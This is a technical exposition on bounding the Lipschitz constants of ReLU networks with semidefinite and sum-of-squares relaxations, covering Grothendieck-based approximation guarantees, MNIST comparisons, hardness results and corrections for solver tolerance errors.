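Even when no rank test succeeds, the Shor relaxation's bound for one hidden layer and the maximum norm is at most 1.783 times the box maximum. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* proves this with Grothendieck's constant K as the factor, which is below 1.783 but not known exactly.

The proof rewrites the problem so that Grothendieck's inequality applies. Let A be the matrix whose column j is neuron j's incoming weights times its output weight. The box maximum is the largest value of tᵀAu over vectors t with entries ±1 and u with entries 0 or 1. Substituting u = (s + e)/2, where s has entries ±1 and e is the all-ones vector, gives ½tᵀA(s + e). Replacing e with τe for a new sign τ does not change the maximum, because if τ = −1, flipping every sign in t, s and τ gives the same value with τ = 1. The objective is now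 half of a bilinear form in the signs t and (s, τ), whose matrix B is A with an extra column containing its row sums.

By Grothendieck's inequality, replacing the signs with unit vectors, as the Shor relaxation does, raises the maximum of such a form by a factor of at most K, whatever the size of the matrix. For the two-neuron network, B has rows (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The maximum is ½ × 4 = 2 over signs and 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 over unit vectors, a factor of 1.21.

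The paper also compares methods on networks its authors trained on MNIST. The bounds are for the score of label 8 in the maximum norm.

| Hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | Box maximum | Shor relaxation | LiPopt-2 | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 256 | 306.98 | too slow | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |

With 16 neurons, trying all activation patterns gives the box maximum. It matches the sampled bound, so the true constant is 175.24 to two decimals. The Shor bound is 6% too high and the LiPopt-2 bound 48% too high. With 256 neurons, the theorem implies only that the box maximum is at least 425.04/1.783, about 238, which is less than the sampled value. The theorem is more useful for ruling out very bad cases than for estimating the error on a given network.

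Polynomial-time methods probably cannot achieve a better factor. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved that, under the unique games conjecture (an unproved assumption in complexity theory), approximating the sign version of the problem within a factor below K is NP-hard. Their result carries over to networks in which each neuron has a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight. The difference between the twins' derivatives ranges over [−1, 1], so the box maximum equals the maximum of the sign version.

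Such a network computes zero at every input, because each neuron cancels its twin, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. Its box maximum can be arbitrarily large, and the Shor bound is at least that large. The factor of 1.783 therefore limits how far the Shor bound can be from a ReLU network's true constant only when some input produces the worst activation pattern, as in the 16-neuron network.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. For p-norms with p strictly between 1 and 2, the paper cites hardness results that rule out any constant approximation factor, even with one hidden layer.

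### No such factor for deeper networks

Unless P = NP, no fixed order of the hierarchy can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a constant factor for every network with two hidden layers. The semidefinite program at a fixed order has polynomial size, so with such a guarantee it could be used to decide efficiently whether the Lipschitz constant is zero or positive, which is NP-hard, as explained earlier.

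Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running-time lower bounds of Froese and colleagues also apply to approximation, so the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the input dimension. An order-k relaxation takes time of about N to a power proportional to k, where N is the length of the network's description. The order needed to guarantee any approximation factor must therefore grow at least in proportion to the dimension.

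These theorems concern the true Lipschitz constant and leave open whether some relaxation stays within a constant factor of the box maximum for two hidden layers. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* notes that maximizing polynomials over a cube can in general encode the maximum independent set problem, which has no constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. But this does not show that norm-gradient polynomials, which are a special class, are equally hard.

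### Errors in the solver's output

Every guarantee so far refers to the exact optimum of a program, but a solver stops when its constraints hold to within a tolerance. Take f(x) = ReLU(1000x)/1000, which equals ReLU(x) and has constant 1. The LipSDP condition for it is

ρd² − (q/1000)² − 2λq(1000d − q) ≥ 0 for all d and q.

With ρ = λ = 0, the left side is −10⁻⁶q². The matrix of this expression has smallest eigenvalue −10⁻⁶, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could accept the solution and return a Lipschitz bound of 0.

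The bound can be repaired by keeping the solver's multipliers and recomputing ρ from them. Here any λ above 5·10⁻⁷ gives a valid bound with ρ = 10⁶λ²/(2λ − 10⁻⁶). Taking λ = 10⁻⁶ gives ρ = 1, while the poorer choice λ = 2·10⁻⁶ gives ρ = 4/3, a bound of about 1.15. For a general network with one hidden layer, the multipliers are first raised until 2Λ − ccᵀ has only positive eigenvalues. The smallest valid ρ is then the largest eigenvalue of WᵀΛ(2Λ − ccᵀ)⁻¹ΛW. Rounding this eigenvalue up, with a proven limit on the rounding error, completes the certificate.

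A sum-of-squares certificate needs a similar correction. If the matrix G behind the squares has smallest eigenvalue −δ, adding δ to its diagonal makes it valid. This adds δ times the sum of the squared monomials, so λ must rise by the largest value this term can take. If G has N rows and all variables lie between −1 and 1, the correction is at most δN. With δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.0026 for HR-2's largest matrix on the digit classifier, which has 2,569 rows. For the same δ but inputs as large as 10, the squares of the 784 inputs alone could require a correction of 0.08. Without a limit on the inputs, the correction could be infinite.

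For a linear program such as LiPopt's, one sets any slightly negative weights to zero and then corrects λ for the leftover coefficients, as described earlier. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the degree-2 program has about 390,000 equations. If each were off by 10⁻⁶, the correction would be 0.39, although typical errors should be smaller.

These corrections need a solution of the certificate program. Pseudo-moments cannot supply one, because any feasible set of them gives a value at or below the relaxation's optimum. If a solver stops early on the moment side, it may report a value below the Lipschitz constant, and rounding the moments will not reveal this.

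The Lipschitz papers with semidefinite experiments mostly treat the solver's value as the bound. Chen and colleagues report Mosek's optimal values and require only that none falls below the sampled lower bound, which they call a basic necessary condition of consistency. That check detects only large errors, since the upper and lower bounds for their digit classifier are almost 5 apart and an upper bound that was several units too low could still pass. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* solves both the moment program and its dual for networks with one hidden layer and finds the same values, which is a better check but not a proof.

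Ebihara and colleagues come closest to a verified result, because evaluating the network at the recovered input gives a lower bound that does not depend on the solver. Their upper bound is still the solver's numerical output, but it would have to be about 5% too low to invalidate the certificate for the digit 2, and a converged solver's error is usually far smaller.
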